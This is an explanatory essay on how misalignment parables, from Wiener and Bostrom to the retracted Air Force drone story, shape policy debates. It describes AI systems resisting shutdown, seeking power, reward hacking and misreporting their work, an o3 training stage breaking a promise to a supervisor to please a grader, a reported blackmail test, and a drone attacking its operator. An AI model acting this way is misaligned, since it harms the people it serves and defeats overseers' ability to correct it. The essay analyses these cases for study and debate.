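# How stories about misaligned AI are used to describe bias, cyberattacks and other everyday harms in policy writing

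## What do the stories about misaligned machines claim?

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers or users want. A misalignment parable is a short story or thought experiment in which a machine does harm by pursuing a goal its makers did not really want. The best known is about the paperclip maximizer, an imagined superintelligence that turns everything, including people, into paperclips because making them is its only goal. Philosophers and computer scientists devised such stories to show how a very capable machine could cause a catastrophe without malice and without anyone intending it.

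Journalists, legislators, think tanks and military writers have since used the stories more widely, to explain biased algorithms, the politics of chatbots, cyberattacks and targeting errors. Most of these are everyday harms, meaning harms short of catastrophe that AI systems already cause or assist, such as discrimination, fraud or a data breach. Some are cases of misuse, in which the harm comes from a person using an AI system as a tool rather than from the system's own conduct. Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass death, extreme damage or lasting loss of human control, though each law that uses the term sets its own threshold. Whether a story about catastrophe can explain a data breach depends on what the story claims, and most retellings leave out much of that.

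### The stories at their source

The modern warning begins with *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) by Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics. Wiener considered machines that learn and that act faster than people can follow. He warned that anyone who gives a machine a purpose and cannot efficiently interrupt it had better be sure that the purpose is the one they really want. For example, if a machine plays war games under rules for victory that do not match what a country actually wants, it may find a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" but loses the country. He also recalled the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns before his master comes home.

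Wiener returned to the theme in *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), a book on the social consequences of cybernetics, where he compared machines to magic that grants wishes literally. In a passage that The Marginalian (2019) reprints, he wrote that people using either "an inexorable magic" or "an inexorable machine" must ask the right questions in advance, without fully understanding how the answers will come about. The book retells W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death at work. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, prefers the story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and found that his food did too.

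In most of these old tales, somebody can take the wish back. The sorcerer returns, and Bacchus lets Midas wash off his gift in a river. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), includes no such rescue. The paper is about superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, and it mentions paperclips twice. Bostrom first wrote that a superintelligence need not want what humans want. It could have an arbitrary sole goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and resist "with all its might" any attempt to alter it. He later described a well-meaning team that makes a big mistake in designing the goal system, so that the machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Nobody asks for paperclips in either passage. Bostrom still concluded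 that the safest course was probably to build superintelligence, with great care, as soon as possible, so that it could help against other dangers such as advanced nanotechnology.

The AI factory manager first appeared in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), where designers put an AI in charge of production and give it the final goal of maximizing output. Bostrom also argued that asking for just one million paperclips would not solve the problem. A machine that reasons in probabilities can never be quite certain that it has reached the target, and since it has no other goal, it has reason to keep spending resources on making sure. The object is deliberately dull. *Paperclip maximizer* (2022) explains that nobody is likely to build such a machine, and that paperclips carry none of the emotion attached to curing cancer or winning wars.

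Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects to the popular version of the story, with its paperclip factory, because it implies that a better-worded instruction would have saved everyone. In his version nobody wants paperclips. Developers try to give a superintelligence some other goal, perhaps a worthy one, but fail, and the machine ends up valuing most highly a tiny molecular shape that happens to resemble a paperclip. It then makes as many of these shapes as the available matter allows. His point was that developers do not know how to make a powerful system pursue the goal they chose, however well they chose it. Researchers now call it outer misalignment when developers state the wrong goal, and inner misalignment when the machine acquires a goal other than the one they stated.

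In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell describes a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. Nobody has programmed it to value its own survival, but it still has a reason to disable its off-switch because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The robot doesn't need to be exceptionally intelligent, and its task is harmless. The example illustrates one step of the larger argument, that almost any task gives a machine that plans ahead a reason to keep running.

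### Why a wrong goal is not enough

In many of the stories, an AI pursues a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want. A proxy can track the true aim quite well until a system optimizes hard for it. LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* cites Yudkowsky's example of an AI that increases the number of smiles, as a proxy for happiness, and ends by "tiling the galaxy with tiny smiling faces".

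Suppose the owner of a paperclip factory wants clips that hold paper, but the software that sets the thickness of the wire maximizes the number of clips per kilogram. At the standard thickness, a kilogram yields 1,000 clips, and 90% of them hold paper. Thinner wire yields more clips, but they are weaker. If *s* is the number of clips per kilogram as a multiple of the standard, and the usable share is 1 − *s*/10, then the software counts 1,000*s* clips per kilogram, while the owner gets 1,000*s*(1 − *s*/10) usable ones.

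| Output multiple *s* | Clips counted (the proxy) | Clips that hold paper (the true aim) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 900 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| 8 | 8,000 | 1,600 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0 |

Both columns rise until *s* = 5, so the software would appear to work well in a trial run within that range. Beyond 5, the count keeps rising but the number of usable clips falls. The strength of the optimization is how far the software can push *s*. A weak optimizer that only reaches 2 produces exactly as many usable clips as a strong one that reaches 8, and the best possible optimizer produces 10,000 pieces of useless wire.

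Computer scientists call this specification gaming, which means scoring well on a stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. They call it reward hacking when it happens in training by reward. It is common, and Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists some unintended actions that current models take to score well, including writing the expected test answers into a program, training on the test set and playing down problems in their own work.

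In the factory, though, the worst result is waste, and the owner fixes the problem by changing the settings. A wrong goal causes an ordinary malfunction as long as the software can adjust only the wire and the owner can reach the controls. Under those conditions, stronger optimization only makes the malfunction more expensive. Plain misuse may involve no malfunction at all, since the system does what its user wants. The catastrophic story needs five premises: a wrong goal, strong optimization, broad planning, resistance to correction, and enough power to prevail.

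Broad planning gives the machine more ways to act. Software that can model suppliers, inspectors, bank accounts and the owner's habits can raise its paperclip count by buying up steel or falsifying quality reports. People who never bought a paperclip may now suffer, but the owner can still switch the machine off. Resistance to correction removes that remedy, because the machine treats being switched off as another obstacle to the count. A machine that resists may still lose. Deep Blue, the chess computer that Bostrom mentions as an example of narrow ability, could have had a terrible goal and no means of acting on it. The stories therefore also assume that the machine is powerful. Bostrom thought it quite possible that the first superintelligence would be unrivalled, able to kill other agents, persuade them or block their interference. Even one that ran on an isolated computer with only a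 text interface might persuade its handlers to let it out.

The thesis of instrumental convergence links planning, resistance and power, so they need not be treated as independent assumptions that each make the whole less likely. It holds that very different final goals call for the same means, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro set out an early version in 2008, and Bostrom's later list of such means includes self-preservation and better technology. Bostrom had already argued in 2003 for another item on that list, preserving one's goals. If a machine wants X and foresees that rewriting itself to want Y would make X less likely, it will not rewrite itself. He offered this as good news, since a friendly superintelligence could then be relied on to stay friendly, but the same reasoning implies that an unfriendly one would be very hard to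 reform.

A simple count shows why this is predictable. Suppose a machine can either accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or keep running, which lets it choose among nine others. If its goal is picked at random, so that each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, the machine does better by staying on in nine cases out of ten, even without a built-in survival instinct. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Alexander Turner and colleagues, 2021) proves a general result of this kind for a broad class of decision problems. The theorem concerns the best plan for a goal drawn from a wide range. It does not show that a trained system will find that plan, or that training draws goals in the same way. But it does mean that when a machine with a wrong goal hoards money and avoids shutdown, the behaviour follows from that goal and the ability to plan, rather than from a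 second fault. It does not follow that the machine will succeed, and the premise about power needs its own defence.

A machine does not have to resist being switched off. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and their colleagues (2017) studied a robot designed to serve its owner's preferences while uncertain what they are. Suppose an action has, by the robot's estimate, a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. The expected value is 2 if the robot acts regardless and 0 if it switches itself off. It is 6 if the robot leaves the decision to an owner who knows the answer and will stop it in the bad case. The robot therefore does better by leaving the switch alone, but this advantage disappears if it is certain of its goal, as a paperclip maximizer is.

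MIRI defends the stories' chain of reasoning as a forecast. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that AI ability has no ceiling at the human level and that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, and very likely the wrong ones. It concludes that the expected outcome of building one with anything like present methods is human extinction. A story about paperclips can usefully show that these steps fit together, but each step needs evidence from outside the story.

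### Would a paperclip AI dare to build a stronger one?

The economist Joshua Gans accepts most of this reasoning but objects that it also applies to the AI itself. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he argued that a paperclip AI would not build a power-seeking AI, because doing so would give it the same control problem that humans face. The argument has also appeared outside economics, in at least one think-tank memo.

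Gans starts from a model of a "jungle" economy, in which agents differ in strength and the stronger can take everything from the weaker. Human strengths run from 0 to 1, and *f*(*s*) is the quantity of resources that a human of strength *s* holds. The AI begins with no strength and can acquire strength *y* at a cost *c*(*y*). It chooses *y* to get the most resources after paying for its power:

maximize ∫₀ʸ *f*(*s*) d*s* − *c*(*y*)

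The AI takes everything if the next person it could overpower always holds more resources than it would use up in gaining the strength to do so. For example, if one unit of resources is spread evenly, so that *f*(*s*) = 1, and reaching strength *y* uses up *y*²/4, the AI's net gain is *y* − *y*²/4. This rises all the way to *y* = 1, where humanity loses everything. If reaching strength *y* uses up four times as much, *y*², the net gain peaks at *y* = ½, and the stronger half of humanity keeps its property. So even before the objection itself is considered, whether the AI takes everything depends on the resources it needs to gain power.

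The objection also assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with targeted goals, and that only an AI specializing in gaining power can gain it. Suppose the paperclip AI considers switching on such a specialist. The specialist would want power and have no interest in paperclips, it would want more resources than the paperclip AI has, and it would soon be strong enough to take them. These are Gans's three conditions for a control problem. The paperclip AI foresees that it would end up making no paperclips, so it leaves the specialist off. It is still willing to employ a research AI, which cannot seize anything. Without power of its own, the paperclip AI must get its steel by voluntary trade, which leaves humans no worse off.

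Gans's argument assumes that an AI can't improve itself while staying committed to its original goal. He concedes that if it can, a takeover is possible again, and he leaves open whether it can. An AI might also avoid the problem by copying itself. Bostrom had already noted that artificial minds, being software, are very easy to copy. If a machine cares how many paperclips exist and not who makes them, a faithful copy has the same interests, so the conflict that drives Gans's result never begins. (Copies that go on learning might develop different interests, so his worry has some force even here.) A machine can also gain power without creating a new mind, by acquiring money, computers or human helpers. And a person can build the power-seeking AI directly, which the paperclip AI's caution would not prevent.

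Gans addresses one reply, that the paperclip AI could simply program its specialist to hand the resources over. He answers that the specialist could never be sure its work was done, and since shutdown is irreversible, it would keep accumulating power in case someone needed more. Bostrom makes the same point about an AI told to make a million paperclips. This is a good answer if the specialist has a different goal, but it doesn't address the possibility that the AI builds a copy of itself. The argument therefore supports a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests, that an AI that wants to keep its goals has to solve its own alignment problem before it can safely build a successor unlike itself. Gans describes his result as a set of conditions that would give some assurance if they held, and says that it is not a call for complacency.

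### Goals that nobody wrote down

Bostrom, writing in 2003, and Gans both reason about a machine with a definite goal. Bostrom's argument that a superintelligence would preserve its goal applied to a system with an explicit, declared goal structure, and he recommended building one that way. In a large language model, however, no line of code states what the model is for. Its developers first train it to predict text and then apply reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Any goal the model comes to pursue results from this process, and the developers have to find out afterwards what it is.

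Training can therefore spread a trait that nobody asked for. Suppose half of a model's attempts at a task show some trait, and those attempts succeed 60% of the time, against 40% for the rest. If training reinforces attempts in proportion to their success, the trait's share rises from 50% to 60% in one round, whether or not the trait caused the success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates the effect in a toy system whose reward function ignores the trait. The trait spread when it correlated positively with reward and declined when the correlation was negative. This process is much closer to Yudkowsky's version of the story than to the factory manager's.

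In a familiar example, a game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run right. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, use the example to introduce a more worrying proxy, the grader itself. A model may learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards, which they call reward-seeking. This is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-aligned one behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

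The team, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. One copy read that the grader prefers one style of code and that users, or OpenAI's leadership, prefer the opposite. The other copy read the reverse. The model is reward-seeking to the extent that both copies follow the grader. The documents had to give another party the opposite preference because a model that learns only what the grader prefers may infer that users prefer it too, and follow it to please them.

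*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) applies its method to successive stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later stages sided with the grader more, while preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then finds that it cannot finish the task without it. A late stage broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9% when they described it as rewarding honesty. An early stage broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

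These effects are large, but the models had no safety training, most of the tests involved code, and the authors limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Reward-seeking may depend on the amount or kind of reinforcement learning, or something about the o3 run may have been unusual, but two models are too few to tell.

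Theory may help determine which. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Until now, most arguments on the subject have been qualitative. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the hypothesis that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. If that is right, the trend in o3 should recur as developers train on a wider range of tasks. Equations about training do not show how dangerous the trait becomes once a model is deployed.

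Some premises of the parables fit current systems better than others. The first, a gap between what developers want and what the system pursues, has experimental support. The premise of a single fixed goal has much less. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model may show on only some tasks, and Redwood Research describes the misalignment of current models as still somewhat incoherent. These experiments leave open whether models resist correction, because the method cannot distinguish a model that pursues approval for its own sake from one that pursues it to avoid modification.

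The literal genie, which does harm by taking the words of a wish at face value, fits worst of all. In one transcript, which Højmark and colleagues describe as cherry-picked and which may therefore not be typical, a user asked a late stage of o3 for a random odd number, and a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model understood the request, reasoned about the grader, and answered 4. Wording the request more carefully would not have helped the user, so Højmark and colleagues want developers to look for reward-seeking while a model is still in training.

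## How do the stories reach the press, legislatures and policy memos?

Many people first met Bostrom's argument through writers who retold it. A few months after *Superintelligence* came out, Urban (2015) explained the argument to a general audience in *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, two posts on his blog, Wait But Why. Muehlhauser (2015) estimated that the posts were probably among the most-read introductions to the subject in nearly a decade. He also corrected many of their details in his friendly response, *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*.

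The Wait But Why version uses handwritten notes instead of paperclips. A 15-person company called Robotica builds Turry, a robot arm that practises writing "We love our customers" on small cards. Turry photographs each card, compares it with samples of human handwriting and gets a rating of good or bad. Its engineers give it the single goal of writing and testing as many notes as it can, as fast as it can, while continuing to improve. With rivals close behind, they break a safety rule and connect Turry to the internet for an hour. A month later everyone on Earth chokes to death, and Turry starts turning the planet into paper, pens and copies of itself.

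The story contains all five premises. Turry's goal leaves out everything people care about except handwriting, and Turry rewrites its own software until it is far more intelligent than its makers. Its plan uses hacked banks, DNA laboratories and hundreds of people it tricks into helping. It hides its abilities and stores copies of its code on other servers so that nobody can stop it, and nanotechnology gives it the power to win.

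Urban simplified the first premise. He told readers that an AI system's motivation is "whatever we programmed its motivation to be", which is easy to remember and makes misalignment look like a mistake in writing the goal. This leaves out Yudkowsky's worry that developers may fail to instil even a well-chosen goal. But Urban made two points that later retellings often omit. He insisted that none of the people warning about AI feared a machine that turns evil, which he called "the plot of every AI movie". He also set everyday harms aside, writing that readers would hear about unemployment but that the only thing to obsess over was existential risk. In his story, the handwriting machine Turry did no harm until it became superintelligent, although its goal was the same throughout.

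### The paperclips in a Washington memo

Nine years later, the original paperclip story appeared in a policy memo, *What are AI Agents?* (Sexton, 2024), written for Third Way, a centre-left think tank where Sexton advised on AI. Most of the memo is a cheerful guide to products, including Alexa, the Humane Ai Pin (a wearable computer) and Devin (a program that writes software). Sexton defines agents as AI systems that do things and treats agency as a matter of degree, so even a voice assistant setting a timer has a little of it. This broad definition matters when he discusses the risks.

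Sexton opens that part with Bostrom's paperclip story, set in the 2030s or later, and adds a user who tries desperately to switch the machine off and call the police. His single paragraph contains all five premises, more than most retellings include, but his AI has the goal somebody gave it, as in the factory-manager version.

His explanation of the mechanism is weaker. Sexton attributes the machine's behaviour to emergence, in which large systems acquire abilities that researchers "cannot reliably predict". He gives reward hacking as one example and instrumental goals as "another kind of unpredictable emergent AI behavior". This gets instrumental convergence nearly backwards, because the thesis is itself a fairly specific prediction. Sexton's own definition of convergent goals, as ones that "can usefully support many different missions", gives a reason to expect them. He could fairly have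 said that nobody can predict which plan a system will find, or how capable it must be before it plans in this way.

The mistake matters to regulators because theory predicts this behaviour, so they can ask developers to check, before release, whether a model avoids shutdown or collects access it does not need. If the behaviour were unpredictable, regulators could do little except wait for it.

Sexton then changes the subject to the algorithms that police, courts, hiring managers, social media feeds and grocery stores already use. He suggests that readers begin with these, and asks whether anything there needs changing "before we start regulating systems that don't yet exist". These examples keep at most the first of the five premises. A hiring program may score applicants on a poor proxy for ability, but it does not scheme against the employer, who can stop using it at any time. Sexton gives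 no argument connecting such programs to the paperclip thought experiment. He relies on the phrase "agentic AI and algorithmic systems", which is broad enough to cover both a superintelligence and software that sets grocery prices. One can think that hiring software deserves attention first without the thought experiment. The word "before", however, makes the two look like stages of one job, which they would be only if fixing hiring software taught regulators how to control a superintelligence.

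His proposals fit the premises better than his examples do. He would limit highly agentic systems in energy, finance and the military, which would restrict their power. He would also have agents ask for permission and log their reasoning, which would make them easier to correct. He mentions an "FDA for algorithms", modelled on the American drug regulator, which would audit systems and publish what it learned about the variables they are designed to optimize. Publishing these variables would help a rejected job applicant, because somebody chose the hiring program's target and can disclose it, but it would help much less with a language model, whose goals nobody wrote down.

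Sexton's endnote cites a 2018 column for the paperclip story. The column is by Gans, the economist who argued that a paperclip AI would hold back from building a power-seeking one. A congressional aide who followed the reference would find a leading critic of the apocalypse scenario, whose objection Sexton never mentions. This is a small slip, of the kind people make when a story is so familiar that they don't choose a source carefully.

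### What legislators made of them

Russell, who did much to popularize the King Midas parable, had used it in testimony to a Senate subcommittee a year earlier, on 25 July 2023. He testified alongside Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), Russell described the "King Midas problem" as the pursuit of fixed objectives that people have specified wrongly. He gave the example of social media companies, which he said trained their algorithms to maximize clicks, and the algorithms learned to get them "by manipulating human users and polarizing societies".

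So experts as well as laymen attach the parables to everyday harms. Russell's example keeps a wrong goal and strong optimization, and it fits up to a point. Clicks are a proxy, and a system that chooses what hundreds of millions of people see can push very hard on it. But nothing in the example resists correction. Russell also acknowledged a limit of the Midas story, adding that with large language models "we don't even know what their objectives are". His claim about polarization was less certain than it sounded. Later in the hearing, he said he had negotiated with a large platform for three years over research access before the company pulled out, and he complained that information about the effects of these systems "is not available to governments and researchers". He was arguing for compulsory access, but the lack of information is also a reason to treat his example as a hypothesis.

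Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, acknowledged that however much he told people about cures and efficiency, "what rivets their attention is the science fiction image" of a device out of control. Russell told a joke about an alien civilization that emails to announce its arrival and gets an out-of-office reply. Blumenthal called the email "a siren blaring for everyone to hear and see" and immediately asked what threatened the 2024 election. The witnesses named disinformation and deepfakes.

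The witnesses kept the harms apart more carefully than the senators did. Amodei sorted them by date, with bias, privacy and misinformation already present, misuse of science coming next, and autonomous models that might threaten humanity further off. Bengio listed four factors that governments could act on: who has access to a system, whether it is aligned, how much raw intellectual power it has, and how widely it can act. The last three largely overlap with the premises of the catastrophic story, and the first covers misuse. Blumenthal later said that superhuman AI made him think of a system that could develop a pandemic virus "on its own", or decide by itself who should be president. Amodei's warning about biology, however, had been about people using AI to make weapons. In his reply he separated the two risks again, saying he expected the biological risk in two to three years and the risk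 from truly autonomous models somewhat later.

The House of Lords had debated the subject the day before. Lord Ravensdale, an engineer, compared the arrival of a superintelligence with the day in 1519 when "the white sails of the fleet of Cortés appeared on the horizon" (Hansard, 2023). Of the five premises, his analogy depends on power. It doesn't involve a mistaken objective, since Cortés wanted the Aztec empire and took it. Ravensdale used the comparison to argue for early regulation and a public research body for AI. Baroness Stowell, who spoke next, warned against "scaremongering about the future". Lord Browne, who also called AI a potentially existential risk, moved on to policing and the pursuit of alleged benefit fraud, which briefings sent to members before the debate had stressed.

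At a hearing on 25 June 2025, Raja Krishnamoorthi used a story about rogue AI to argue against China. He was the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which published the hearing as *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). His first exhibits included a therapy chatbot that had encouraged a teenager to get rid of his parents, Chinese software for identifying Uyghurs, and a robot dog firing a machine gun. He then played a clip that he introduced as coming from *The Matrix* and said showed "the last of humankind fighting a rogue AI army". A few sentences later he said that China was pushing to dominate artificial general intelligence (AGI), "which will inevitably seek to surveil and suppress us at every turn". It is unclear from his wording whether he meant that China or the AGI would do this.

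The two fears conflict, because a surveillance state needs obedient AI and a rogue army obeys nobody. Krishnamoorthi kept the premises about resistance and power but replaced the wrong goal with hostility, which gave him the film plot that Urban had told his readers to forget. Each of his two bills addresses one of these fears. The first, which he and the chairman introduced that day, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian models, and the argument for it is based on where the data goes. The second, the AGI Safety Act, would require AGI "to be aligned with human values" and to comply with the laws that apply to humans. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, agreed that this was common sense but regretted that nobody has any idea how to do it.

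Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, also objected that the clip was not from *The Matrix*, though he conceded that such half-right associations can lead Congress to true conclusions. He quotes the policy analyst Peter Wildeford, who called the hearing the most serious congressional discussion of AGI in history. In the passage he quotes, Wildeford leaves out the line about surveillance and takes the rogue army as a literal warning about machines, so within a week the story was again about loss of control.

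Other members related the threat to everyday harms. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, had read about a test in which Anthropic's model Claude attempted blackmail to avoid being replaced. He worried that "my computer could turn on me and use my banking data", which would be a data breach carried out by the computer itself. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, made a sounder connection between present harms and catastrophe. She said people are still struggling to manage models that hallucinate, show bias and behave unpredictably, and that these are "likely the simplest of systems that we will ever have to deal with". Her argument was that anyone who cannot manage the easy case should expect trouble with the hard one, which does not require treating bias as a small loss of control. The inference holds only if both cases require some of the same skills, which evidence could test.

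On 8 January 2026, Lord Fairfax of Cameron opened a House of Lords debate on keeping advanced AI controllable. He thanked ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on superintelligence, for helping him prepare the speech (Hansard, 2026). He said that people talk about pulling the plug, and he recommended *Ex Machina*, a film "where the AI does not allow the plug to be pulled out". He did not explain there why an AI would resist being switched off. His requests did match the catastrophic version of the story, since he wanted the government to acknowledge a threat of extinction, prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and champion an international agreement to prohibit it.

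Outside groups had supplied material to others as well. Baroness Browning quoted a briefing from the Institution of Engineering and Technology, and Baroness Cass dropped some of her quotations because earlier speakers had already used them. Baroness Foster said that developers grow modern AI rather than build it piece by piece like a machine, a phrase that Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network had used before the House committee the previous June. This description is a better account than either film of how a language model might acquire a goal that nobody chose.

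The examples given by Foster and Baroness Kidron contain little of the catastrophic story beyond the word "control". Foster's own were talking teddy bears, and chatbots that young people had become attached to before taking their lives. Kidron was worried about dependence on American suppliers, and mentioned a £240 million defence contract with the software company Palantir. She said AI will evade control "because we have designed systems in which no one is responsible".

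### Why loose words are useful

In sociology, a "boundary object" is something that groups with different purposes can share because it is loose enough for each to use in its own way and stable enough for all of them to recognize. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer introduced the term in 1989, in a study of a zoological museum where professional scientists and amateur collectors worked with the same specimens for different reasons. "Control" worked like this in the House of Lords. Peers who feared superintelligence, unsafe toys or foreign suppliers could all press the government to act without agreeing on which of these was the problem. Drafting a bill is harder because the bill has to define what must stay under whose control, and a clause on superintelligence would do nothing about unsafe toys.

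The legal scholar Matthijs Maas describes something similar in *AI is Like…*, a review of metaphors in AI policy. He writes that allies may gather around a term because it is clear or because it is vague, as with "ethical AI". Alliances around a vague term rest on what lawyers call an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people support a measure without agreeing on the reasons for it.

Maas distinguishes five stages at which a metaphor can influence what happens to a technology. It can affect what engineers and investors build. Enthusiasts, for example, kept electric cars going through a downturn by thinking of them as computers on wheels. It can influence which disciplines study the technology's effects. It can put an issue on the regulatory agenda. It can then make some remedies look more natural than others. If officials think of AI as a product, for instance, they reach for product-safety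 law, which may overlook dangers that arise during development. Finally, it can influence legislatures and courts. American law protects websites from liability for what their users post, so a company's liability for its chatbot may depend on whether judges compare the chatbot to a search engine or to an author.

The debates suggest that the misalignment parables are most useful at the third stage. Blumenthal said outright that the image of a runaway device is what holds people's attention. The parables help less at the fourth stage, because each premise suggests a different remedy and speakers seldom include all five. Maas's table of 55 analogies has no row for the paperclip maximizer, but parts of the story appear under several other analogies. "Optimization process" draws attention to wrong targets and reward hacking, while "agent" suggests problems of incentives and delegation. "Driver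 of global catastrophic or existential risk" raises the question of whether to pause development. A legislator who has heard only "paperclips" might adopt any of these analogies.

The language around these stories matters too, and *Narrative Frames* (Stone, 2026) offers a vocabulary for describing it. Stone grouped 685 metaphors from MetaNet, a database that grew out of the work of George Lakoff and Mark Johnson, and checked the groups against 82 studies of political language to produce a list of 49 frames. Each frame highlights certain problems, causes, moral judgements and solutions, and obscures others. For example, WAR supplies an opponent and makes the contest zero-sum, JOURNEY/RACE makes speed desirable, and the idea of an arms race combines the two.

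This helps to explain how the House hearing received the story of the rogue army. The chairman had opened by announcing a space race and a new Cold War, so listeners who wondered whose army it was were likely to think of a rival country. Stone warns that talk of a race can crowd out due diligence, and one member later asked whether too much emphasis on safety would slow America down. One witness replied, "Absolutely." Jack Clark of Anthropic disagreed, arguing that airbags and seat belts had helped to sell cars. Witnesses can also challenge the metaphors used in a hearing. Clark questioned a comparison with the Manhattan Project, pointing out that private companies had built the most advanced AI.

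Stone's method has limits, some of which Stone acknowledges. It draws only on publications in English, and nobody has checked whether different readers would sort the metaphors the same way. Readers might disagree about the parables. Midas belongs under MYTHICAL/CLASSICAL and a runaway factory under MACHINE, but Sexton's "paperclip monster" could equally go under ANIMAL/BEAST.

### Has a metaphor ever changed a policy?

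Maas's best example is the word "cyberspace". For over a decade the American military described the internet as a domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space, and he credits this language with expanding the military's role in cybersecurity and supporting the creation of US Cyber Command. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* makes the slightly weaker claim that the word "helped justify" these steps. The difference matters because officials who already wanted a new command would have looked for a word to justify it. Without a comparable country that used another word, nobody can say how much "cyberspace" contributed.

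Experiments deal with that problem, but they measure people's opinions about policy rather than changes in policy. In a 2011 study that Maas describes, participants who read about crime as a "beast" recommended law-and-order measures, while those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to measures like those used in public health. A majority of the second group still preferred law and order, but it was a smaller majority than in the first. The record of campaigns is also mixed. Vivid accounts of the injuries that weapons cause helped the movements to ban blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines, but the same approach did less for the campaign against "killer robots".

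The evidence that misalignment parables influenced policy is even weaker than in the Cyber Command case. The parables have certainly reached legislators, and may well have won AI risk some time on the agenda, but speeches are poor evidence of what persuaded the speaker. The AGI Safety Act looks like the best candidate because Krishnamoorthi announced it minutes after showing his clip, but he told the committee that he was already working on the bill.

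## How has military writing used the stories?

Legislators took most of their stories about rogue machines from philosophers and film studios, but the armed forces have one of their own, in which a drone kills its operator. When it first spread, in June 2023, many people believed the US Air Force had seen this happen in a simulation.

### The drone that attacked its operator

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a summit on the future of air combat held at the Royal Aeronautical Society in London on 23 and 24 May 2023. Robinson and Bridgewater wrote up the event for the society in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, and The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* reprints their passage on Hamilton.

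In Hamilton's story, a simulated drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human operator made the final decision on whether to strike. The drone earned points for each site it destroyed. The operator sometimes refused permission, which kept it from earning points, so it killed the operator. The trainers then taught it that it would lose points for killing the operator, and it attacked the communication tower that the operator used to call it off.

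The story was spreading by 1 June, when the programmer Willison (2023) quoted it on his blog. The War Zone, a defence news site, reported it as an account of a test and compared it to *The Terminator*. On 2 June the society added a notice to its write-up, in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and called the simulation a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. An Air Force spokeswoman also denied that any such simulation took place. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023) could not establish where outside the military the thought experiment came from. That same day, someone posted an Instagram video of a YouTuber telling the story as news. Three days later, Tuquero's *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation* (2023) rated the claim false.

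Hamilton retracted his account of the test, saying that the Air Force had never run it and would not need to run it to see that "this is a plausible outcome". A real test would have shown that a particular way of training a drone produced this behaviour, but the thought experiment is only as reliable as its assumptions.

Four of the five premises are clearly present. The drone has a wrong goal, since it scores points for destroying sites whether or not the operator agrees. It plans broadly enough to work out that the refusals come from a person and reach the drone through a tower. It optimizes hard enough to look for a second method when the first starts losing it points, and it resists correction both times. The fifth premise, power, is only local, because a drone with missiles can kill one operator but cannot defeat the air force that owns it, so the story stops well short of catastrophe.

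The second step is the more instructive one. Suppose there are ten sites worth ten points each, and the operator refuses permission for three of them. An obedient drone scores 70 and one that kills the operator scores 100. If the trainers deduct 50 points for killing the operator, that plan now yields only 50 and obedience looks better. But destroying the tower still yields 100. The trainers have made one method of disobeying expensive and left the motive alone, and they could go on adding penalties for as long as the drone could think of new methods. They would do better to award points only for strikes that the operator had approved. A dead operator approves nothing, so the drone would then have a reason to keep the operator alive. (It would also gain by getting more approvals, perhaps by exaggerating the threat.)

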